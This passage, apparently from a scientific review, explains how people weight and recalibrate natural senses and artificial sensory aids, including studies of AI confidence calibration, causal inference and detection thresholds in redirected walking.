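Relying more on the tone as sight gets worse doesn't show that a person is averaging the two. Someone who switches between them, using only one on each trial, can produce the same shift by choosing the tone more often. Only averaging makes a person more precise than their better source, so someone who shifts toward the tone without that gain in precision is probably switching.

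Scheller and colleagues prefer this explanation for those who did not gain, and it fits another of their results. When they reversed the learned rule, so that the tone went down where it should have gone up, 50 of 59 people became less precise. Those people were clearly not ignoring the tone, but the reversal would also make someone less precise if they relied on the tone on some trials and on sight on others.

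Switching can't be the whole explanation, because a group of only switchers should have done worse with both cues than with the better cue alone, and this group did about equally well. A mixture of people who average and people who switch would produce that result. The measurements also came from different trials. The experimenters measured the weights on trials where the cues differed by 1.5 just noticeable differences, and some people may have noticed the gap and switched on those trials, while averaging when the cues agreed.

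Scheller and colleagues' results still differ from those of Negen and colleagues. Scheller and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested only 10 to 12 people per group, and that these groups might by chance have included more people who combine signals. The training also differed. Negen's participants spent their first two sessions learning the echo with feedback, while Scheller's had only ever heard the tone together with a moving square.

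### A signal straight to the cortex

The strongest evidence that an artificial signal can be combined with the natural senses comes from two monkeys. In *A learning–based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration*, Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015) trained them to reach for an unseen target with their arm hidden. The direction in which a field of dots moved indicated the target's direction, and the dots' speed indicated its distance. The experimenters could make this cue less reliable by reducing the share of dots that moved together.

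The experimenters gave the same information through eight electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch and body position. Each electrode represented a different direction, spaced 45° apart, and pulsed faster the closer the target lay to that direction. The distance to the target changed the pulse rate on all eight. They assigned the directions without regard to what the nearby neurons normally respond to, so the signal may have meant nothing to the monkeys at first.

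Other laboratories had already shown that monkeys can learn to read brain stimulation as a code. The review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes owl monkeys that learned to tell four patterns apart and used them to choose the door with food behind it. Dadarlat and colleagues wanted a signal that changed continuously as the animal moved. Their monkeys first learned the task with the dots alone. The experimenters then added the stimulation and, over many sessions, cut the share of dots moving together to 20 or 25%, which made the stimulation increasingly useful.

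The monkeys eventually learned to reach the target using stimulation alone. *Study Puts More Natural Movement for Artificial Limbs within Reach* (Farley, 2014) reports that they could do so even in a dark room. They did about as well with stimulation alone as with dots alone when 15 to 25% of the dots moved together. When the two cues were about equally good, the monkeys reached faster and straighter with both than with either alone. The scatter of their first movements came close to the predicted minimum, especially near the level of dot noise they had trained on. In one monkey, the weight on the dots rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the dots became clearer, close to the predicted weights. The other monkey's errors with the two cues were too similar for the experimenters to measure its weights well. Because scatter also fell when the monkeys had both cues, switching between the cues can't explain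 the result.

Two monkeys managed what half of Scheller's students did not, but they had thousands of trials and a signal that changed from moment to moment with their own movements. Philip Sabes, the senior author, thinks that the brain links signals that change together, and that it will link an entirely new signal to a familiar one in the same way. The monkeys improved with both cues before they could use the stimulation alone, which supports his view because it suggests that they were not learning a code first and applying it afterwards. This evidence is limited, because the monkeys needed extra instruction before they would start moving on stimulation alone and may have understood the signal earlier than they showed.

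There is less evidence from implants in people. Risso (2022) calls the results with upper-limb amputees encouraging, and the studies it cites as support include this monkey study and the single-case study in which an amputee judged the size of cylinders from vision and nerve stimulation.

### Perceiving or reading?

A practised user might perceive the world through such a device, or might work out what its signals mean. The difference matters in practice because someone who works out what a tone means still has a separate visual estimate to compare it with, and may notice when the two disagree. If the tone has merged with sight, there may be no separate estimate left to compare.

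The philosopher Ophelia Deroy and the cognitive scientist Malika Auvray argued in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (2012) that using a sensory substitution device is best compared to reading. Earlier writers had mostly asked which sense a user's experience belongs to, such as whether a blind person in Bach-y-Rita's chair is seeing or feeling. Deroy and Auvray think neither answer fits. A reader understands words through the marks on a page but still sees the marks. Reading also has to be taught, and it builds on the vision and language the learner already has. Similarly, a vOICe user still hears sounds, learns the code by instruction, and relates it to what they already know about space. On this view, the device adds a layer on top of hearing or touch rather than a new sense.

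The rival view goes back to Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who argued in 2001 that an experience is visual because of how the input changes when a person moves. A cup looks larger as a person approaches it and shifts sideways in view when they turn their head. A camera under the user's control produces the same changes, whatever part of the body receives them. Bach-y-Rita's participants fit this account, because they came to report objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, but vibrations on their backs when somebody else controlled it. In 2010, Jamie Ward and Meijer described two long-term vOICe users who called their experience visual. Both had been able to see earlier in life, so they may have been drawing on visual memory. Ward later compared such experiences to synaesthesia, in which one sense involuntarily triggers experiences typical of another.

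The reading comparison is also less damaging to the rival view than it first seems, because a skill can begin as slow decoding and become automatic. Fluent readers, for example, can't look at a word in their own language without reading it. The question is then how automatic the skill has become for a given user.

A gain in precision is the standard sign that people combine two signals, but it doesn't establish whether they perceive the new signal or read it deliberately. Someone who reads "302 cm" on a display could become more precise by consciously averaging it with their own impression. So the gains of Negen's participants are compatible with either explanation. Goeke's results fit reading better, since people seem to have chosen between the belt's signal and their body's own signals according to how they judged each one.

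Aston and colleagues tested directly whether shape had changed how colour looked, and found no sign that it had. But their test for forced fusion had little chance of finding any when the weight on shape was close to zero. In a 2007 study, Marc Ernst taught people to link an object's brightness with its stiffness, and found that they began to fuse the two after about 500 trials. The memory colour effect seems harder to create. Aston and colleagues mention unpublished work in which Karl Gegenfurtner's group failed to produce it, first by training people on red triangles and blue squares for at least ten hours, and in another study by having them carry woollen balls around for weeks.

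The weight experiment offers the best evidence for perceiving. People who lift two objects of equal weight usually feel that the one that looks lighter is heavier, even when they know about the illusion. Before their 12 hours of training, none of Kristiansen's six participants showed this illusion with the printed lines. Afterwards two did, and a third had a significant effect in the opposite direction, as that person also had with visible sand. But the illusion and the gain in precision did not always occur together. Of the two people who were more precise with both cues after training, only one had the illusion, and the other person with the illusion showed no gain.

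Kristiansen and colleagues also describe an experiment with golfers, who know that practice balls are much lighter than real ones. When the experimenters secretly made the two kinds weigh the same, experienced golfers felt the practice balls as heavier, while people who did not play felt no difference. The golfers had learned as adults, over a great deal of play, to associate a small difference in appearance with a difference in weight. So adults can acquire a cue that changes what they feel, but the laboratory studies, with at most 12 hours of training, probably ended while most participants were still consciously interpreting the signal.

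## How people judge reliability, and how their senses shift

The averaging rule gives the headset a weight of 0.8 because its noise is 5 cm and the eye's is 10 cm. Users don't start out knowing these figures, so they have to judge the reliabilities themselves, and a wrong judgment can leave them worse off than if they had no headset.

### What a wrong weight costs

If a person gives the aid a weight w, the variance of their combined estimate is w²σ²(aid) + (1 − w)²σ²(eye), where both σ are the true standard deviations. The person's beliefs about the aid affect this variance only through w.

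Suppose that the headset's true standard deviation is 20 cm but the user believes it is 5 cm. They still give it a weight of 0.8. The variance is 0.8² × 400 + 0.2² × 100 = 260, and the standard deviation is about 16 cm. The user would have done better with the headset off, at 10 cm, and they think their noise is 4.5 cm. The opposite error is to believe that a 5 cm headset has 20 cm of noise:

| True noise of headset | Noise the user believes | Weight on headset | Noise of combined estimate | Best possible |
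|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 20 cm | 5 cm | 0.8 | 16.1 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 5 cm | 20 cm | 0.2 | 8.1 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 0.2 | 8.9 cm | 8.9 cm |

The user who underrates a good headset loses most of its benefit but still does better than by eye alone. In general, an aid helps as long as its weight is less than twice the best weight, which follows from setting the combined variance equal to the eye's variance and solving for w. For the 20 cm headset the best weight is 0.2, so any weight above 0.4 does harm. For the 5 cm headset, twice the best weight is 1.6, and since a weight cannot exceed 1, the headset never makes the user worse than their unaided eye.

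The weight depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels, so a person who underrates their own eyes relies too much on the headset, just as one who overrates the headset does.

### Noise in the signal itself

People can sometimes see how noisy a signal is. In Ernst and Banks's experiment with the raised bars, people reset their weights within a second because they could see how badly the dots were scattered. People can also adjust their weights to a signal's precision when they feel an object through a tool. Tongs change how far the hand opens for an object of a given size, and so how precisely the hand can feel that size. Takahashi and Watt (2014), in *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, simulated tools with different ratios of hand opening to object size and found that people's weights took account of each tool's effect on the precision of touch.

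A number on a display has no visible blur, so users have to learn how noisy it is from how much it varies, which seems to be harder than judging blur. Ernst, Burge and Banks, in *Resolving visual-tactual incongruity depends on sensory reliability*, studied how quickly people correct their pointing when vision and movement disagree. Visible blur changed the rate of correction, but noise that people could discover only over many trials did not.

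People can sometimes adjust to noise that nobody has told them about. In Fang and Stocker's *Sequential evidence accumulation adapts to changing levels of evidence reliability* (2026), people saw eight samples one after another and estimated the position of their hidden source. The noise had three levels, which the experimenters did not disclose. When the samples were noisier, people weighted the eight more evenly. They also got feedback on their performance after every trial, so they may have learned to adjust from that rather than from the scatter of the samples.

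If a headset rounded its readings to the nearest metre, it would hide most of their scatter, and its wearer would have little evidence of how reliable the readings are.

### Feedback on outcomes

The wearer could also walk up to the car and measure. In laboratory studies, people often look at a surface whose visual cues disagree and then check it by touch. *Experience dependent visual cue integration* (2001) reports that people compare what they see with what they feel, even involuntarily, to judge how reliable each visual cue is. They could learn two sets of weights at once and use each in its own context. In *Reweighting visual cues by touch* (2011), van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues report that when touch agreed with only one of the visual cues, 52 trials with conflicting cues shifted a cue's weight by 0.18. They argue that the weights must therefore depend on each cue's accuracy as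 well as its variance, unless touching the surface changes how precisely people see it.

Cesanek and Domini (2019) found in *Depth cue reweighting requires altered correlations with haptic feedback* that people reweight a cue when it stops rising and falling with what they feel by touch. If the cue is wrong by a constant amount, they keep its weight and correct for the offset. So a user with excellent feedback might keep a weight of 0.8 on a headset that reads 12 cm too far, which would do no harm if the user had learned to subtract the 12 cm.

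### Felt confidence

Without feedback, people may go by how sure they feel. Confidence usually rises with accuracy, so it is hard to tell which of the two determines how much weight people give a signal. Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, separated them with two kinds of moving dots. In the "high-energy" display, half the dots moved in the main direction and 30 to 45% moved the opposite way. In the "low-energy" display, a quarter moved in the main direction and at most about 7% moved the opposite way. The remaining dots moved at random. The 99 participants judged the main direction less accurately with the high-energy dots (d′ was lower by 0.4 to 0.9), but were 0.3 to 0.5 points more confident on a four-point scale.

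The same people then judged whether white noise was moving left or right as it faded out in one ear and faded in at the other. Meanwhile, dots moved on the screen in a random direction that matched the sound's about half the time, and the experimenters told people to ignore them. The best weight for the dots was therefore zero. On average people gave them a weight of 0.25, with 0.29 for the high-energy dots and 0.20 for the low-energy ones. They were also worse at judging the sound's direction than when they heard it alone, and the loss was greater with the high-energy dots.

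Gao and colleagues explain both results by the strength of the observer's internal evidence. High-energy dots give evidence that varies more from trial to trial, so more trials give very strong evidence, sometimes for the wrong direction. A person who says "sure" whenever the evidence passes a fixed level will therefore say it more often with these dots. Strong evidence also has more influence on the judgment of the sound. On this account, the same evidence produces both the confidence and the influence, so people need not consult their confidence when they combine sight and sound. A model with one fixed weight per person for both kinds of dots fitted the data far better than one that weighted sight and sound by their reliability.

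In the first group of 24 people, confidence and accuracy were both higher with the high-energy dots, so only the other 75 people provide a real contrast, though the pattern of results was similar in every group. The weights also depend on a calculation that allows for how clearly each display shows its direction. On a simpler measure, the difference in d′ between trials where the dots agreed with the sound and trials where they disagreed, the low-energy dots had the larger effect (0.80 against 0.61). Participants also had to ignore one cue rather than combine two. Gao and colleagues predict that people will overweight an unreliable cue that feels certain when they combine cues too, but have not tested this.

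If they are right, people could give an aid more weight just because its signal is more striking. The people on Goeke's rotating platform, who relied too much on a vivid belt signal, may be an example.

### Displayed confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which users could take as a direct guide to how far to trust it. But the scores are often miscalibrated, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for the miscalibration.

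In one study, 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether their judgment was right. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking at them was no help, and the AI was right half the time. Participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

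The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four AIs. The table gives the median confidence of each AI before rounding, calculated from the distributions that the researchers used, and how often participants judged the AI correctly:

| AI's confidence | Median when right | Median when wrong | Participants correct, trials 1–10 | Participants correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
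| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who used the scores perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time. People quickly learned about the overconfident AI, accepting 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers model the learning with two quantities. One is baseline trust, b, and the other is sensitivity to the displayed confidence, which they write as w and which appears here as s to keep it apart from the weight of a cue. If c is the confidence on the screen and v is the probability that the person gives to the AI being right, then

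log(v / (1 − v)) = b + s × log(c / (1 − c)).

A person with b = 0 and s = 1 takes every score at face value. After each outcome, the error is δ = g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times δ. Sensitivity changes by the product of a second learning rate, δ, and log(c / (1 − c)), so it changes most after scores far from 50%. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe how animals learn to expect food or a shock.

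The average starting values were b = 0.60 for trust and s = 0.69 for sensitivity, so people began by treating a score of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right, and a score of 80% as about 83%. If the AI shows a person 80% and is wrong, the error is −0.83. The fitted learning rates for the overconfident AI's mistakes were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so b falls to 0.22 and s to 0.63. The next time the person sees 80%, they will treat it as a 75% chance.

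Over the 50 trials, average trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and trust in the underconfident one rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 for every AI except the reversed one. With these values, a person would start to believe the overconfident AI at a score of about two thirds, close to the ideal of 73%, so people had learned roughly where the threshold should be. But the ideal sensitivity, before rounding, would have been 8, so they were still too unsure of scores on either side of the threshold.

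The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who had it were still correct at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other AIs. Those who learned the reversal reached an average sensitivity of −2.15. The rest ended at 0.01, so they had stopped using the confidence score. Both groups had started by expecting high confidence to mean high accuracy, and those who failed changed their sensitivity very little after surprises.

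The model matched 75% of individual decisions. The experiment was also close to ideal for learning, since participants got an immediate verdict on every answer and the scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Unlike people making a joint decision with an AI, participants had no useful evidence of their own to weigh against its confidence. Feedback can be much scarcer outside the experiment, and a driver in fog may go a whole winter without learning how far away any car was.

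### When a sense itself shifts

Weighting sources by their reliability reduces noise but does not correct bias. When two sources keep disagreeing, at least one of them must be biased, though the disagreement does not show which. People respond to persistent disagreement with sensory recalibration, a lasting shift in what they perceive through one sense.

The best-known case is the ventriloquism aftereffect. An experimenter repeatedly plays a sound with a light that is always, for example, 10° to its right. Afterwards, people hear the sound too far to the right when it plays without the light. The shift is usually 10 to 50% of the discrepancy (Kramer, Röder and Bruns, 2020, *Feedback Modulates Audio-Visual Spatial Recalibration*). A single exposure can produce it, and it grows with longer exposure. People who wore prisms for days or weeks while going about their lives adjusted more completely.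 The aftereffect occurs even when people notice the discrepancy or try to ignore the light.

If vision shifted by the same fraction towards a headset that overestimates distance by 12 cm, the wearer, using vision alone, would afterwards judge cars to be about 1 to 6 cm farther away than they are. The gap between the visual and headset estimates, which could have exposed the headset's bias, would shrink by the same amount. However, these experiments paired natural senses, and a learned signal may not shift vision as much.

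### Which sense gives way

Burge, Girshick and Banks (2010), in *Visual-haptic adaptation is determined by relative reliability*, had people look at and touch surfaces whose seen and felt slants disagreed, and varied how reliable vision was. As vision became less reliable, it shifted more and touch shifted less. They concluded that each sense shifts in proportion to the other's relative reliability. By that rule, in the fog with a 10 cm gap, the eye would make 80% of the total adjustment and the person's reading of the headset would make 20%. If thicker fog doubled the eye's noise, the eye's share would rise to 94%.

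Zaidel, Turner and Angelaki (2011), in *Multisensory calibration is independent of cue reliability*, had people and monkeys judge whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. A moving platform indicated one direction and a pattern of moving dots indicated another, 10° apart according to a later review, *Walking humans and running mice*. Nobody told the subjects which was right. Both senses shifted towards each other, but the sense of balance always shifted more than vision, by a factor of 1.75 in people and 2.30 in monkeys, however reliable each cue was. Yet the same subjects weighted the two cues by reliability when combining them.

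Zaidel and colleagues argue that how much each sense shifts depends on a slowly changing estimate of its accuracy, and that balance shifts more than vision because it is less accurate. This strategy makes sense because fog makes vision noisier without biasing it. On this account, vision would make the same share of the adjustment in thin and thick fog.

Later experiments have given mixed results on whether reliability affects adaptation. *Audiovisual spatial recalibration but not integration is shaped by early sensory experience* cites studies of children in which reliability affected how far a light shifted the perceived location of a simultaneous sound, but not the aftereffect. *Multisensory Perception of Contradictory Information in an Environment of Varying Reliability*, which combined vision, touch and hearing, found that adaptation did change with reliability.

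*Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception* (Hong, Badde and Landy, 2021) proposes a third account that could explain both results. In its model, the size of the shift depends on the distance between the position a sense registers and the position the person finally perceives. The perceived position depends on how likely it seems that the sound and the light came from the same thing. With a very sharp light, a discrepancy is easy to notice, so the person treats the sound and the light as separate events and hearing shifts little. With a moderately blurred light, the two seem to belong together and the light draws the perceived sound towards it, so hearing shifts more. With a very blurred light, the person places the event close to the sound, so hearing again shifts little. Experiments that use different ranges of blur could therefore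 find that the shift rises, falls or stays the same as blur increases.

Six people took part in the experiment, which used three levels of blur. As the light became more blurred, the shift in hearing rose and then fell in three people, rose steadily in two and fell steadily in one. An account based on reliability alone predicts a fall for everyone, and one based on a fixed ratio predicts no change. The third account, which can produce a rise, a fall or a peak, was the best fit for five of the six people. This support is weaker than it may seem, because such a flexible model is hard to refute with six people. Blur also had no statistically significant effect for the group as a whole, so some of the variety may be measurement error.

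In *Precision-based causal inference modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2025) showed people 250 pairs of a light and a sound separated by a fixed delay, then measured the delay at which the two seemed simultaneous. Participants completed nine sessions with different delays of up to 0.7 seconds. The shift in their perception grew with the delay at first, then levelled off or even shrank. A model in which people simply correct any asynchrony they notice predicts little shift for small delays and more for large ones. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes a similar pattern in space, where the aftereffect is strongest for small to moderate offsets. A small error in a headset may therefore change its wearer's vision proportionally more than a large one, so someone tampering with the readings could have more effect by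 altering them a little at a time.

### What feedback changes

In 2013 Zaidel, Wei Ji Ma and Angelaki repeated the heading experiment with rewards that showed which cue was correct. According to *Walking humans and running mice*, reliability now affected how the cues shifted. When the less reliable cue was inaccurate, only that cue shifted. When the more reliable cue was inaccurate, both shifted together, so the inaccurate cue improved and the accurate one got worse.

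On their account, this happens because people compare the feedback with their combined estimate and then correct both senses by the same amount. In the fog, the headset reads 12 cm too far, which makes the combined estimate 9.6 cm too far. If the wearer learns this from feedback and moves both sources 9.6 cm nearer, the corrected headset reading is 2.4 cm too far and the eye's estimate is 9.6 cm too near. The combined estimate is then exactly right, since 0.8 × 2.4 − 0.2 × 9.6 = 0, but a wearer who takes the headset off will see every car 9.6 cm too near. Real shifts are smaller and slower, but accurate feedback on the final judgment can still make an accurate sense inaccurate. Zaidel's group suggest that the shift that happens without feedback would then gradually bring the two senses back into agreement.

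Kramer and colleagues had 18 people point to sounds that came with a displaced light. After each answer, an arrow showed the size and direction of the error, and people earned money for small errors. The experimenters calculated the error from the sound's true position in half the sessions and from the light's in the other half, using the same lights and sounds in both. When feedback was based on the sound, the light had less influence on people's answers and there was no aftereffect in hearing. Vision did not shift either, perhaps because the task was to locate the sound, so people had no reason to correct their vision.

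In the sessions with feedback based on the light, an arrow showed participants the wrong location for the sound, and their hearing shifted towards the light as usual. A headset wearer who checks a distance by taking a second reading from the same headset is also relying on feedback that can repeat the same error.

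## When a disagreement is noticed and how large an error can pass

If a wearer judges a car to be 280 cm away and the headset reads 320 cm, the headset has probably measured something else, and the wearer should ignore its reading. Noise alone often produces smaller gaps, so a slight error in the aid can go unnoticed.

### One source or two

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) describes how an ideal observer would decide whether two signals have the same source, a problem it calls causal inference. The observer needs the two readings, their noise, a prior probability that the readings have one source, and a rough idea of where objects usually are. Suppose the wearer starts at even odds, and objects in the fog lie around 3 metres away with a standard deviation of 50 cm.

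If there is one car, only noise can separate the two readings. If there are two objects, the readings can fall anywhere in the usual range, so a 40 cm gap is unremarkable and a 2 cm gap is something of a coincidence. When the readings lie equally far on either side of 3 metres, the evidence favours one source by a factor of

4.57 × exp(−0.0039 × gap²),

with the gap in centimetres. The 4.57 comes from √[(100 + 2500)(25 + 2500)] / √[100 × 25 + 100 × 2500 + 25 × 2500], where 100, 25 and 2500 are the variances of the eye, the headset and the scene. At even odds, the probability of one source is this factor divided by one plus the factor.

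The ideal observer does not then simply pick the likelier explanation. To judge how far away the visible car is, they mix the weighted average of both readings with the eye's reading alone, in proportion to the two probabilities. The headset's weight is therefore 0.8 times the probability of one source. (The table leaves out a slight pull towards 3 metres.)

| Gap between eye and headset | Probability of one source | Headset's weight | Shift of the estimate towards the headset |
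|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.81 | 0.64 | 3.2 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.76 | 0.60 | 6.0 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.49 | 0.39 | 7.8 cm |
| 30 cm | 0.12 | 0.09 | 2.8 cm |
| 40 cm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 cm |

The shift is greatest, at about 8 cm, when the gap is 17 or 18 cm. It falls sharply at larger gaps, so a moderately wrong reading does more damage than a very wrong one. The size of the shift depends heavily on the prior. A wearer who starts out 95% sure that the headset is measuring the right car can be pulled by up to 18 cm, at a gap of about 27 cm.

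Körding and colleagues tested the theory on 19 students, who saw a brief flash and heard a brief burst of noise, each at one of five positions 5° apart. The students pressed one key to report where the flash was and another to report where the sound was. With only four adjustable numbers, the model explained 97% of the variation in how often they pressed each key. When fitted to half of the data, it explained 96% of the variation in the other half. A model in which people always average the two locations explained only 56%, and it predicted that the flash would shift where students heard the sound much more than it did.

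The students' fitted prior probability of a common source was 0.28. It may be this low because they had learned that flash and sound rarely coincided: their positions were independent and matched on only one trial in five. Someone who has bought a headset to measure the distance to objects in front of them has reason to start with a much higher prior.

The model can attribute a gap only to noise or to a second object, so it leaves out sources that measure the right car but are consistently wrong. This limitation also matters for aids, because an observer who followed the model would treat a headset that always reads 10 cm too far as unbiased but noisy.

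### When the separate readings are lost

A wearer can assess a gap between two readings only if they still have both. Hillis and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, tested whether people keep both. Participants had to find the odd one out among three objects, two of which were identical. The experimenters changed two cues in the odd object in opposite directions, so that the weighted average could stay the same.

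In the fog example, the equivalent test would have two cars at 300 cm by both eye and headset, and a third at 340 cm by eye and 290 cm by headset. With weights of 0.2 for the eye and 0.8 for the headset, the third car also averages 300 cm (0.2 × 340 + 0.8 × 290 = 300), so a person who has only the average would find all three alike. A person who can still use the estimate from their eyes alone would pick out the third without much trouble, because the 40 cm difference is nearly three times the noise of a comparison by eye.

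When both cues were visual (the difference between the two eyes' views and the gradient of a surface's texture), people lost information that either cue alone would have given them, an effect called forced fusion. When one cue came from sight and the other from touch, they kept the information from each. This difference is reasonable because two visual cues from one spot nearly always belong to the same surface, whereas a hand may be holding something other than what the eyes are looking at. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) concluded that the mechanism for combining sight and touch is specialised for signals that coincide in space.

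In Körding's terms, forced fusion is the case where the prior probability of one source is 1. *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference* likewise treats odd-one-out tests as a problem of inferring whether there is one source or two, and attributes the failure of earlier models to their fixing the answer in advance.

People who fuse an aid's signal with their own perception no longer notice when the two disagree. Asked whether the headset agrees with their eyes, they will honestly answer yes, however large the gap has become. The risk should probably be greatest with aids that redraw the picture, because these work inside vision, and smallest with a number on a display. Fusion can also occur between vision and other senses. Ernst's participants came to fuse brightness with stiffness, and Aston and colleagues list an earlier report of fusion between sight and balance during body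 rotation.

### A constant error

Suppose that the wearer has kept both readings, and that the headset always reads 10 cm too far. The gap between eye and headset varies with a standard deviation of √(100 + 25) = 11.2 cm, even when the headset is unbiased. An unbiased headset will differ from the eye by 10 cm or more on 37% of looks, and the biased one will do so on 54%, so a single look is weak evidence of bias. Yet if the wearer averages the readings with the usual weights, the error moves their estimate by 8 cm. A wearer who starts at even odds and discounts large gaps, as in the table above, still ends up about 4 cm out on average.

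A written record would expose the error quickly. The average of n comparisons has a standard error of 11.2/√n:

| Comparisons averaged | Standard error of the average gap | A 10 cm error, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 cm | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5.6 cm | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2.8 cm | 3.6 |

An average gap 3.6 standard errors from zero would arise by chance about once in 3,000 such records. This test works only if the wearer judges the distance by eye before looking at the headset's figure and then writes both down, which few people would do unprompted.

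Ignoring the headset whenever it looks badly off, the obvious alternative to keeping a record, works less well than one would think because of a selection effect that Körding and colleagues found in another laboratory's data. People had pointed to where a sound came from and said whether it shared a cause with a flash. When they said it did not, they pointed to the side of the sound's true position farther from the flash. This happens because people mostly judge the two to be separate when sensory noise has shifted the sound's perceived position away from the flash.

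The same thing would happen in the fog. Suppose the wearer rejects the biased headset whenever its distance reading is more than 22 cm beyond their own visual estimate (two standard deviations of the gap). This would happen on about one look in seven. On those looks, the headset's reading is on average 13.6 cm too far, and the visual estimate is 14.4 cm too near. Relying on the visual estimate instead would not improve accuracy, because its own error is part of what made the gap large.

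### Why a better aid can mislead further

A 10 cm error does more harm in a precise aid, which earns more weight. But precision also narrows the normal spread of the gap, so a given error stands out slightly more. To compare aids fairly, the last column of this table takes an error as large as the normal spread, which is about equally hard to spot in each case:

| Aid's noise | Best weight on the aid | Shift from a 10 cm error | Normal spread of the gap | Shift from an error as large as that spread |
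|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.20 | 2.0 cm | 22.4 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.50 | 5.0 cm | 14.1 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 5 cm | 0.80 | 8.0 cm | 11.2 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.96 | 9.6 cm | 10.2 cm | 9.8 cm |

The last column equals σ_E² / √(σ_E² + σ_H²), where σ_E is the eye's noise and σ_H the aid's. It rises as the aid improves but never exceeds σ_E, so the size of the error that can pass depends mostly on how well the person judges without the aid. If thicker fog doubled the eye's noise to 20 cm, an equally inconspicuous error in the 5 cm headset would shift the estimate by 19 cm instead of 9 cm. People need the headset most when they are least able to check it, which is also when someone tampering with the readings could cause the largest unnoticed errors.

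### A slow drift

Sensory recalibration gradually moves the eye's estimate towards the headset's, but the calculations so far treat the eye as a fixed reference. In an illustrative model with invented rates, the headset's error grows by 0.2 cm with each use, and the eye's estimate moves towards the headset's by 5% of the current gap.

The gap then changes by 0.2 − 0.05 × gap on each occasion, so it stops growing when 0.05 × gap = 0.2, at 4 cm. The errors themselves go on growing:

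| Occasions | Headset's error | Eye's error | Gap | Error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 cm | 1.4 cm | 2.6 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 50 | 10.0 cm | 6.3 cm | 3.7 cm | 9.3 cm |
| 100 | 20.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 19.2 cm |
| 200 | 40.0 cm | 36.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 39.2 cm |

After 200 occasions, the wearer misjudges every car by nearly 40 cm, with or without the headset. The headset's estimate and the wearer's own then differ by only 4 cm, about a third of the normal spread in that difference. The wearer would need to record more than 30 comparisons to detect this gap at two standard errors, and even then the gap would badly understate the error.

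The outcome depends on how fast the headset drifts relative to how fast the eye adapts to it. If the headset drifted by 1 cm at a time, the gap would settle at 20 cm, and the wearer might well notice. The model also leaves out everything else that corrects eyesight, such as reaching the car sooner than expected. Suppose such experience removes 5% of the eye's own error on each occasion, while the headset drifts by 0.2 cm. After 100 occasions the eye is 9 cm off and the gap is 11 cm. The gap then widens by 0.1 cm each time, so the wearer would eventually notice the drift, but only after a long while.

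### Redirected walking

Virtual-reality engineers have been measuring unnoticed errors like these for about two decades, because virtual worlds are bigger than the rooms people explore them in. In redirected walking, the headset slowly rotates the scene while the user walks. A user heading for a virtual tree turns with the scene to keep facing it, and so walks along a curve while seeing a straight path. The headset supplies the visual signal, while the user's balance and muscles still register the true movement.

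Most later work starts from Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues (2010), *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*. Participants in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory walked through a virtual copy of Münster. In one test they followed a straight virtual pavement for 5 metres while the scene rotated by 5 to 30°, then said whether their real path had curved left or right. Steinicke and colleagues set the threshold at 75% correct answers, halfway between chance and a perfect score. The 12 participants reached it when the path turned by 13° over the 5 metres, which is an arc of a circle with a radius of 22 metres.

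In the other tests, people compared real and virtual movements. They could not reliably tell a 90° turn of the virtual scene from real turns of between about 73° and 134°. For each metre they walked, the headset could show them moving between 0.86 and 1.26 metres without them reliably noticing the difference.

By the same 75% standard, a constant error of up to 0.67 × 11.2 = 7.5 cm would pass in the fog. A 10 cm error would be just above the threshold, since a wearer asked on each look whether the headset read further or nearer than their eyes would answer "further" 81% of the time. But this test is unusually demanding because people know what to look for and must answer every time.

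### How firm are the thresholds?

The figure of 22 metres has not held up well. *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking* (Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) obtained 11.6 metres with one estimation method and 6.4 metres with another. Grechkin and colleagues also criticised the left-or-right question, because it reveals that the path was curved and may make people search for the curve. For turning on the spot, Steinicke's limits were 49% and 20%, but Grechkin and colleagues cite another study that put them at about 11% and 5%. Estimates that differ by a factor of three or four can't all describe a fixed property of human perception.

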